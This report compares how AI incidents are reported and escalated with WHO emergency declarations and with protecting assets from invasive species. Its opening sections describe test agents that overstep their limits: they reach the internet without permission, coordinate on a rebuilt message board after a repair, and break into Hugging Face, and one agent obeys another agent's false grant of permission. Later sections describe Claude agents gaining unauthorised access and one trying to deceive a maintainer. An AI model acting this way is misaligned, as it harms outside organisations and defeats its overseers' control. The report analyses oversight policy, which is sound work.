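| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, then repairs the affected service and resumes evaluations |
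| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and regain internet access |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
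| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

This was behavioural contagion on a fairly large scale, with agents taking up goals from one another. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and 700 that joined the attack. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted permission that it had no authority to give. Others read the messages and refused to take part. The repair in early July happened to erase the whole board. OpenAI restarted its evaluations without knowing what it had erased, and within days the agents had built another board.

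The record mainly suggests that from late May to early July, OpenAI's staff saw the activity without understanding it. They noticed it in late May and again on 27 June, and on 5 July they treated its effects as an ordinary security fault. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

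The delay from 8 to 19 July happened mostly because OpenAI did not see what the agents were doing. It had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its role in the intrusion the day after making the connection, so the record doesn't show that it hid the incident. But Hugging Face had already published its own notice and was investigating, and OpenAI had little hope of keeping its role secret. Its quick disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, in which agents took over a German website.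 OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, but the report does not establish whether the company knew about it.

The outside investigators did not look into this question either. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and corrected the problem. OpenAI also restricted the period they could study, to 7–13 July according to Forlini and to 26 June–13 July according to Mission Local. Both periods exclude late May, when a team saw the activity but the information did not reach the people who later needed it. It is unknown whether the team lacked a clear way to raise the matter or was reluctant to interrupt the work.

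On 27 June, the staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since required responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Being unsure about an alert is now a reason to stop, but only if someone has classed the alert as severe.

### Rules that require AI companies to tell

Governments and companies have responded with laws, voluntary guidance and outside observers.

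| Arrangement | What it covers | Deadline | Effect on the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Small penalty for silence; confidentiality makes telling cheaper |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same incidents | 72 hours | Somewhat larger penalty for repeated violations |
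| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Large fines for silence |
| US agencies' practices of October 2026 | Preparation for, response to and reporting of incidents with rogue agents | None | No direct penalty or reward |
| Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever each agreement allows | None | Higher chance that outsiders find out |

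The Hugging Face intrusion arguably fell outside the American state laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the intrusion met all these conditions, and a California official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold".

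Under the international health rules, by contrast, officials are supposed to report unusual events that might spread, before they have done much harm. By those two tests, OpenAI would have had something to report in late May. Messages between agents that should have been isolated from one another were unexpected, and unauthorised internet access meant that the trouble could spread to other people's systems. Arnold and Llerena likewise want reporting to cover unexpected events and safety failures, while keeping the burden of each report light.

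Deadlines would not have helped in July either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, which starts New York's 72-hour limit when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly a day later, within either limit. These deadlines speed up reporting by companies that already know about an incident, and slow reporting wasn't the main problem here.

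When a company knows about an incident, the size of the penalty for hiding it can affect whether the company reports it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's as $1 million per violation. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million in delayed training and legal bills and bring it no help, and that if outsiders discovered a hidden incident, the company would lose the same $50 million and pay the penalty too. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $450 million to make disclosure worthwhile. With an 80% chance, it would have to exceed $12.5 million. A $1 million penalty would be enough only if the chance of discovery were above about 98%. Europe's maximum for a provider of a general-purpose model is more likely to matter,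 since it is the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, but it is less clear that the European duty covers a research model that a company never releases.

California also makes reporting less risky for companies, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. But another part of the law could discourage companies from looking for risks. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where companies file these reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a company's risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. A government that fears sanctions has the same incentive to stop searching for cases.

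In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would include the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the messages in May or the incident of 5 July, which mainly involved OpenAI's own systems.

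On 20 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency shared ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices could help a company that wants to notice and understand such incidents sooner, but they don't change the reasons a company may have to keep quiet.

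None of these arrangements offers AI companies a benefit comparable to the vaccines and crop reimbursements that encourage governments and growers to report. An advance agreement among AI companies to share the cost of pausing work after a reported incident would be closer to the Australian deed. As with farmers, though, a company that expects reimbursement has less reason to secure its tests, so payment would have to depend on verified precautions.

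### Observers inside the companies

Reports by embedded assessors, outside researchers who work within an AI company, are the closest equivalent to the unofficial reports that WHO relies on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

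Assessors can act on all three causes of silence. They may look where staff don't, and they have less stake in a harmless explanation. An assessor who had heard about the activity in late May and attended the review of 5 July might have connected the two. Assessors also make discovery more likely, which in the example above cuts the penalty needed to induce disclosure from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $12 million.

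But the companies chose these assessors and agreed the terms with them, so assessors who hope to keep their access have a reason to be tactful. A few people also can't watch everything at a company that runs thousands of agents. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Mandatory oversight would prevent a company from ending all outside scrutiny after an unwelcome report. However, a company that expected the state to order a shutdown would have a stronger reason not to report incidents, unless the assessors were likely to find out.

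## Declaring an emergency in time and being believed

Once a threat is reported, someone has to decide whether to alert everyone else. For infectious disease, WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Under the International Health Regulations, the event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

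### What a declaration does

The Director-General consults the country where the event is happening and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, but neither has a veto. If the country agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare one before the committee meets. In May 2026, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first Director-General to do so, over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to WHO (2026).

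*World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* lists the practical results of a declaration as information for every member state, a committee, and a set of temporary recommendations. Other organisations may also act on the declaration. In May 2026, a group that wants vaccines, tests and drugs ready within 100 days of an emergency started its 100-day count, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). WHO released another $3.4 million from its contingency fund.

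The regulations bind 196 countries, but the recommendations are only advice, so WHO cannot make a government test travellers or reopen a border. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) recommended that all countries keep their borders open, because closures push people toward unmonitored crossings. WHO had also advised against travel restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency, but the United States announced a ban on most foreign visitors from China the next day.

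### Nine declarations

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviews the 66 committee statements issued up to early 2020 and is the source of many of the earlier dates below.

| Emergency | First notification or alert | Declared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 days |
| Polio | No single notification | 5 May 2014 | Not measurable |
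| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Zika and neurological disorders | 1 December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 62 days |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox, worldwide | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 days |
| Mpox, central and eastern Africa | No single notification | 14 August 2024 | Not measurable |
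| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

The 2026 declaration had the shortest delay in the table, but it did not come early in the outbreak. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April. According to WHO (2026), the provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test and found nothing, and a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May. By then health authorities had counted 246 suspected cases. Growth from one case to 246 in three weeks would require a doubling every 2.6 days, which is hardly possible for a disease that takes up to 21 days to cause symptoms and seldom spreads before they appear. Even if many of the suspected cases were other illnesses, the virus had probably been spreading since long before 24 April.

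Six months after the declaration, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. The outbreak in eastern Congo that took 350 days to become a PHEIC ended with about 3,500 cases. Responders in that outbreak had an effective vaccine, but none exists for the Bundibugyo virus. Fighting hampered both responses. The date of a declaration evidently explains only a small part of how an outbreak ends.

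### Four disputed decisions

The 2014 Ebola declaration is the clearest case of a late alarm. The committee did not meet until 6 August, when Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria all had cases. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak had met the legal conditions for an emergency since March and that the delay led to unnecessary deaths. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* traces part of the problem to the regulations, which give less weight to a country's need for outside help than to its number of cases, so a poor country may have to wait for a declaration until its epidemic is large.

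The committee declined to recommend a PHEIC for the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. At the first two meetings it expected the virus to spread no farther than neighbouring countries, and it debated whether a declaration might do more harm than good. By the June meeting the virus had reached Uganda. The committee called the event extraordinary, acknowledged international spread and asked other countries for more money and support, yet concluded that the event did not meet all three conditions. It is hard to see which condition was missing. The committee seems to have been weighing the side effects of a declaration, which are not among the conditions. It changed its advice in July, days after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

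In January 2020, WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met for two days. On the first day it lacked enough data from China to decide, and on the second its members split almost evenly and called an emergency declaration premature. A week later they recommended one. Confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800 that week, although part of the increase came from laboratories catching up. Jee (2020), one of the committee's 15 members, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to prompt countries with weak health systems to prepare. The week's delay probably mattered less than it appears to, since most Western governments made little use of the six weeks that followed.

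The committee on mpox advised against declaring an emergency in June 2022. In July nine members were still against and six in favour, and Tedros declared the emergency anyway. Countries had by then reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths. Opponents pointed to the low severity of the disease and its concentration among men with many male partners, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Cases began to fall within weeks, but vaccination and people's own caution had started before the declaration, so the fall does not show whether Tedros or the majority was right.

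Mullen and colleagues found that committees applied the conditions inconsistently. In its first statement, the Zika committee recommended a PHEIC without mentioning international spread or the need for a coordinated response. The 2016 yellow fever committee acknowledged both but recommended against a PHEIC. Committees treated limited knowledge of the virus as a reason to call H1N1 and Zika extraordinary, but not MERS, which was also new.

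### When to sound the alarm

Nobody can wait for certainty while a containment window is closing, so a declaration is a decision about how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the event is a real emergency, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss from delay if the emergency is real. Declaring costs (1 − p) × C on average, and waiting costs p × L. Declaring is therefore better when

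p > C / (C + L).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm costs $2 billion in lost trade and wasted effort, and that waiting another week in a real emergency costs $38 billion. Declaring then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a real emergency is above 2/40, or 5%. If the Director-General declared an emergency for every event right at that threshold, 19 in 20 of those alarms would be false.

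After that many false alarms, governments would learn to ignore the next alarm, and C should include this effect. If each false alarm made the next real one 10% less useful, it would cost a further $3.8 billion, raising C to $5.8 billion and the threshold to about 13%. Credibility is a reason to raise the threshold, but in this example the threshold stays far below the near-certainty that committees have sometimes wanted.

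L is only the damage that a prompt alarm would avoid, which may be far less than the total damage. It is small if the window has already closed or if nobody would act on the alarm. A milder alarm can have a much lower probability threshold. If a preliminary alert cost $0.2 billion and avoided half of the $38 billion, it would be worth issuing at a probability of about 1%. Tedros asked for intermediate levels of this kind in 2020 because he thought the all-or-nothing choice was holding committees back.

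The regulations aim for maximum security against disease with minimum interference in trade, a goal that Pielke traces to the nineteenth century in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*.

### The alarms of 2009 and 2020

The H1N1 influenza declaration of April 2009 is the usual example of a false alarm. Early reports from Mexico suggested a deadly virus. In June WHO declared the highest phase on its separate pandemic scale, and governments bought large amounts of vaccine that they never used. Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths, although a later estimate put the total between about 150,000 and 575,000. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear.

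Under the threshold rule, someone who rightly acts at a probability of 10% will be wrong nine times in ten, so the mild outcome alone is not a fair criticism. A better criticism is that WHO had been reluctant to name the members of its Emergency Committee, so outsiders could not tell a reasonable bet from a decision that suited vaccine makers.

*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* links the overreaction of 2009 to WHO's hesitation over Ebola five years later. This may be part of the explanation, but WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was already spreading, which it would not have done if it had simply become afraid of declaring emergencies.

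Governments responded slowly in January 2020 even though the emergency was real. Earlier false alarms do not explain this well, because the previous PHEIC, over Ebola in Congo, was also a real emergency. England's chief medical officer was waiting for WHO to use the word "pandemic", which then had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, a month before WHO declared a PHEIC. Governments that had a plan for the first days of an outbreak hardly needed the declaration, and the rest did not know how to act on it. WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a review committee's conclusion that extra alert levels would not have solved this, and that countries could have acted faster by meeting their existing obligations.

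### The new top level

WHO's member states nevertheless added a level, the "pandemic emergency", through amendments to the regulations that they adopted on 1 June 2024 and that took effect on 19 September 2025. The definition, reproduced in Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, covers a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has led to, or is at high risk of leading to, each of three outcomes: wide spread across countries, overwhelmed health systems, and substantial social or economic disruption. The disease must also require a faster and broader international response than an ordinary PHEIC.

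The new level gives "pandemic" a legal meaning, so officials who wait for the word are now waiting for a defined decision. But it sits above the PHEIC, whereas the intermediate levels that Tedros wanted would have made a first alarm easier to raise. It could even weaken the PHEIC, if governments come to think that anything short of a pandemic emergency doesn't concern them. Tedros ruled out the higher level for the 2026 Ebola outbreak, and WHO rated the global risk as low.

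The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, objecting that they threatened national sovereignty, although they give WHO no power to impose measures on a country. Other countries, including Italy and Israel, also rejected them. A state that rejects the amendments remains under the older version, so the same outbreak can now have a different legal status in different countries.

WHO is also no longer the only international body that can declare a health emergency. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, can declare a public health emergency of continental security, and it did so over mpox in August 2024, a day before WHO declared its own emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents this power as a pivotal development for a continent that had relied on WHO's committees. Having a second body that can declare an emergency makes it less likely that one hesitant official delays everyone,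 but it may also lead to more false alarms.

### Who could declare an AI emergency

No international body can tell all governments at once that an AI system is out of control, the way the WHO Director-General can declare an epidemic an international emergency. Companies usually learn of an AI incident first, but they have reasons to stay quiet. Governments can act within their own borders, and California is considering a power to order emergency shutdowns.

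An official with the power to declare an emergency would not know when to use it. Somani and colleagues reported in 2025 that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing a loss of control, did not agree on which AI abilities could lead to one, and that companies' safety frameworks handled escalation differently. Somani and colleagues also warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They recommended shared criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources, regular escalation drills and protection for whistleblowers. Several governments have since introduced reporting duties for AI companies, but those duties do not determine when to sound a general alarm.

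The most developed proposal for graded alarms is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. It lists seven behaviours to look for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. Documented examples of these behaviours then determine which of five warning levels above a baseline of zero applies.

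| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No worrying behaviour anywhere |
| 1 | Examples only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
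| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

On 6 August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. In one of them, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. After this became public, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six runs, across three incidents, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unauthorised actions during its own tests, 15 of them by an agent running Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, that agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project, who turned it down.

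IST's definitions do not clearly support the Level 2 rating. All the agents were taking part in tests, which points to Level 1, though IST replies that they reached real systems. A consistent pattern at two companies points to Level 3. In the British case, IST found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, and it lists three behaviours in one case as a sign of Level 4. Verma, in IST's *Q&A* (2026), explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. People did stop the activity in all of these incidents, so Level 2 or 3 seems reasonable, but that test is not in the published levels. WHO's committees have also had trouble applying conditions that looked clear on paper.

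OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". IST uses the phrase too, and Steven Kelly, a former FBI official, notes that police forces rarely authorise warning shots, which are a last effort before matters escalate. The comparison with AI is loose because an accident isn't intended as a warning. People have to decide afterwards what it meant, and no rule obliges anyone to act on OpenAI's description or IST's rating. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and several state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, but these are ways to investigate a past event.

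Britain has proposed an international agreement that could in time support a common alarm. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure would provide information on which to base an alarm. The subjects announced so far do not include who would sound it or what governments would then do. The health regulations suggest that governments will accept a duty to share information more readily than an official who can tell them what to do.

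### Evidence before harm

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national priority. Under the threshold rule, 5% is the right point to act when a delay would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. Calling something a priority does very little harm, so a far lower probability would justify it. Cutting off cloud regions does a great deal of harm, so 5% might not be enough.

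The 2026 Ebola declaration shows what evidence can justify an alarm before the size of a threat is known. People had already died, but laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo and two in Uganda. WHO relied on signs that the virus was spreading undetected. Eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive, a rate so high that testers were probably missing many more cases. The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, which suggested separate chains of infection.

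Similar signs could be useful for AI. If the same unauthorised behaviour appeared within weeks on systems with no known connection, responders should suspect either an unseen route between them or a common cause in how developers train models. Another sign is the share of runs in which a search finds trouble. Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is reassuring if the search was good at finding such cases. But the earliest incident dated from April and came to light only in late July.

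If the behaviour returns after a repair, that is stronger evidence, because it bears directly on whether people can correct the system. OpenAI's agents built a new message board within days of losing the old one, and a rule that treated such a return as an emergency would have applied before they reached Hugging Face. An operator's request for outside help could also be a trigger, as *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes for disease. Another could be one confirmed copy of a model running on machines the model's owner does not control, unless someone had stolen the model or published its weights.

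How strong a sign must be depends on the response it would trigger. Suppose responders think that 1% of odd incidents are real emergencies. To raise that to 5%, enough for an alert in the earlier example, a sign must be a little over five times as likely in a real emergency as in a harmless incident. To raise it to 50%, which a disruptive shutdown might require, the sign must be 99 times as likely. An unexplained repeat of the incident might justify an alert. Few signs short of actual harm would justify a shutdown, except perhaps a system that kept running after its operators tried to stop it.

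Test results are weaker triggers for declaring an emergency. Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently under test, and the worst results of 2026 came from tests with some safeguards switched off. The number of incidents in tests will also grow as companies run more of them, even if models become safer, so an alarm should depend on the rate of incidents per run.

Agreeing on the triggers in advance would make an alarm easier to believe. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve how officials decide what to report to WHO. Mullen and colleagues want each committee to publish its evidence for and against every condition. If an AI alarm later proved false, people could check whether the evidence had met the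 published triggers and forgive an honest mistake without having to trust whoever made it.

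## Protecting assets once containment has failed

An alarm may come too late to stop a threat, or governments may do too little in response. If the threat becomes permanent, managers can still turn to asset protection, which Hester and Bland (2024), in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, describe as finding the best way to live with an introduced species. Managers stop trying to change pest numbers and judge their work by the condition of what they protect, so a programme can succeed while the pest goes on spreading.

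### Choosing what to save

Managers can't protect every asset, because each one costs money to protect for as long as the threat lasts. The emerald ash borer, for example, kills nearly every untreated ash tree. Injecting insecticide into the trunk protects a tree for two or three years, and contractors typically charge about $10 per inch of trunk diameter. A street tree 20 inches across therefore costs about $80 a year to protect, which makes treating whole forests unaffordable. A city with 10,000 such trees and $100,000 a year can protect about 1,250 of them. It will probably choose healthy trees in busy streets and parks and cut down the others before they fall and injure someone.

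Conservationists protect native animals by giving them places that introduced cats, foxes and rats can't reach. Islands are the best such places. Hester and Bland report that 85% of about 1,200 attempts to eradicate mammals from islands have succeeded. In a country whose mainland is still full of rats, eradicating them from an island is a way to save a few species.

Fences can do the same job on the mainland. The Arid Recovery reserve in South Australia keeps cats, foxes and rabbits out of 123 square kilometres of desert, and staff have brought back bilbies and burrowing bettongs, two small marsupials that had vanished from the area. The bettongs multiplied until they damaged the vegetation, since few predators were left to eat them. Australia also built rabbit fences thousands of kilometres long, and Hester and Bland note that most attempts to contain a pest with physical barriers have failed.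 A fence around a reserve is much shorter, so staff can patrol all of it.

Protection can also be very narrow. In the Seychelles, extensive rat control did not relieve the pressure on the critically endangered black parrot, so conservationists built nest boxes that rats could not enter. The parrots then bred more successfully, though the rats remained.

Many campaigns shift to protecting assets after eradication fails, without anyone deciding to change the aim. The surviving assets are then those whose owners acted first or could afford protection. Hester and Bland also advise managers to keep monitoring the pest, because a new tool may make a discarded strategy feasible again, as sterile flies did for screwworm eradication.

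### Shielding in the United Kingdom

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United Kingdom tried to protect selected people in a similar way. Its scientific advisers first discussed "shielding" on 13 March 2020, and the policy was in place within ten days, according to *Rationale for the shielding policy for clinically vulnerable people in the UK* (2023). No earlier study had shown that it would work. Health services searched their records for clinically vulnerable people, such as those with severe lung disease, certain cancers or organ transplants, and wrote to them, urging them to stay at home and keep apart even from their own families, at first for 12 weeks. The programme ran for ten months over two periods and eventually covered more than 4 million people.

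The government and its partners delivered food parcels and prescriptions. People who could not work from home were eligible for sick pay or the furlough scheme, which paid most of them 80% of their wages (*The cost of implementing the COVID-19 shielding policy in Wales*, 2023).

*Did the UK's public health shielding policy protect the clinically extremely vulnerable* (Snooks, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) compared shielded people in Wales with everyone else. Known infection rates were 5.9% among shielded people and 5.7% among the rest, but the shielded people were older, sicker and tested more often. *Evaluation of the UK's COVID-19 public health policy "Shielding"* (Snooks, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) then made a fairer comparison, between 123,293 shielded people and 120,997 others of similar age, sex and past use of hospitals.

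| Outcome after one year | Shielded | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for the virus | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Tested positive | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Suspected hospital-acquired infection | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Death related to COVID-19 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Death from any cause | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that shielding reduced infections or deaths from COVID-19. But the death rate from all causes was twice as high among shielded people, so the matching had not made the groups equally ill, and the difference in COVID-19 deaths is weak evidence about the policy's effect. The infection figures are more informative, though testing distorts them. Among people who had a test, 15.7% of the shielded and 18.9% of the others were positive, so shielding may have prevented some infections that don't show up in the totals.

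The comparison also measures only what the letters added to a national lockdown. In a later survey, 91% of shielded respondents and 86% of the others recalled strictly avoiding contact in March 2020. Still, the letters changed how people lived. About 60% of shielded respondents never went out for shopping, leisure or travel, compared with 28% of the others, and 35% were always scared to go outside, compared with 17%. Shielded respondents also had higher depression scores.

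Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion for England in *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths*. They fitted a transmission model to the health records of 24 million patients and used surveys to estimate how many people each group met. They then simulated the epidemic as if shielded people had met as many others as unshielded people of the same age. They estimate that by 1 December 2020 shielding had prevented about 2,800 deaths among shielded people, a reduction of 23%, and about 4,500 in the whole population.

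This result depends on surveys, from which Filipe and colleagues had to identify shielded people by whether respondents considered themselves at high risk. Some of those people would have stayed at home even without a shielding letter. The model's central estimates add up to only about two-thirds of the recorded deaths outside care homes, so the percentages are probably more reliable than the counts.

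The English and Welsh findings conflict less than they seem to. Shielding reduced everyday contacts, which Filipe and colleagues modelled, but it could not keep sick people out of hospital. In the Welsh study, 19% of shielded people had an emergency admission within the year. In Scotland, the share of severe cases outside care homes attributable to hospital attendance peaked at 65% during the second wave, according to *Relation of severe COVID-19 in Scotland to transmission-related factors and risk conditions* (2021). Snooks and colleagues conclude that preventing infection by health workers should take priority over telling patients to isolate.

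The choice of whom to protect also limited what shielding could achieve. *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations* (Jani, Ho and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.3 million people in the west of Scotland, of whom 2% were on the shielding list and 27% were at moderate risk. According to Snooks and colleagues' summary, people on the list were about 58 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as low-risk people, and those at moderate risk about 25 times. Because the moderate-risk group was so much larger, these figures imply that it suffered roughly three-quarters of the deaths, which even perfect shielding of the people on the list would not have prevented.

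Protection also depended on wealth. Jani and colleagues note that deprived households followed the advice less. A Liverpool study reviewed by Snooks and colleagues estimated that during waves of infection shielding cut deaths by 73% in affluent areas but by 25% in the most deprived areas, possibly because richer people had more room to keep apart.

The list was also useful for vaccination. By the end of the first year, 90% of eligible shielded people had received a vaccine dose, compared with 71% of the matched group, and the shielded people usually got theirs at least a week earlier.

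### Care homes

The shielding programme was not meant to include care-home residents, although Snooks and colleagues found more than 1,000 of them on the Welsh list. Care-home residents were among the people at greatest risk, and they could not isolate from the staff who washed and fed them. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a COVID-19 test. In the first wave, COVID-19 killed about 19,000 care-home residents in England and Wales.

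Sweden had fewer restrictions on the general public but banned visits to care homes. In December 2020, a government commission concluded that the strategy of protecting the elderly had failed. It blamed weaknesses in elderly care that the authorities had known about for years, but considered the general spread of the virus the main cause of the outbreaks in care homes.

### How protection leaks

Simple arithmetic shows why the surrounding epidemic matters so much. Suppose a shielded person has c contacts a day, a fraction p of those contacts are infectious, and each infectious contact passes on the virus with probability b. The chance of infection on any one day is about c × p × b. The chance of escaping infection for n days in a row is (1 − cpb)^n, so the risk over the whole period is

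1 − (1 − cpb)^n.

The table gives the risk over 90 days if b is 5%, for a shielded person with 2 contacts a day and an unshielded person with 10 (the figures are invented).

| | p = 0.1% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded | 0.9% | 16.5% |
| Unshielded | 4.4% | 59.5% |

Shielding reduces the risk of infection by 80% in the small epidemic and by 72% in the large one. But a shielded person in the large epidemic is almost four times as likely to be infected as an unshielded person in the small one. To get the risk back down to 0.9% when p is 2%, the shielded person could have only one contact every ten days, which is impossible for someone who needs daily care.

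Care homes are more exposed because many people go in and out. If 20 staff come to work in a day, the chance that at least one is infectious is 2% when p is 0.1%, and 33% when p is 2%. One infected resident can then infect the others.

The risk to a shielded person depends on the prevalence, p, among the people they meet. Testing carers every day and sending infectious ones home reduces p, even if the virus is common outside.

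### The dispute over focused protection

By the autumn of 2020, some scientists wanted to protect vulnerable people instead of restricting everyone, an approach that Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya (2020) called "Focused Protection" in the *Great Barrington Declaration*. The three, professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, argued that lockdowns were lowering childhood vaccination rates, reducing cancer screenings, and worsening heart disease and mental health, and that working-class and younger people bore most of the burden. They called keeping children out of school a "grave injustice".

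The Great Barrington Declaration argued that the old and infirm were more than a thousand times as likely to die of COVID-19 as the young. It held that, with or without a vaccine, every population would eventually reach herd immunity, the point at which the rate of new infections is stable, so policy should aim to minimise deaths and social harm until then. People at minimal risk should live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society protected those at high risk. Nursing homes, for instance, should use staff who were already immune, test other staff and visitors often, and rotate staff as little as possible. Retired people living at home should have groceries delivered and meet their families outdoors.

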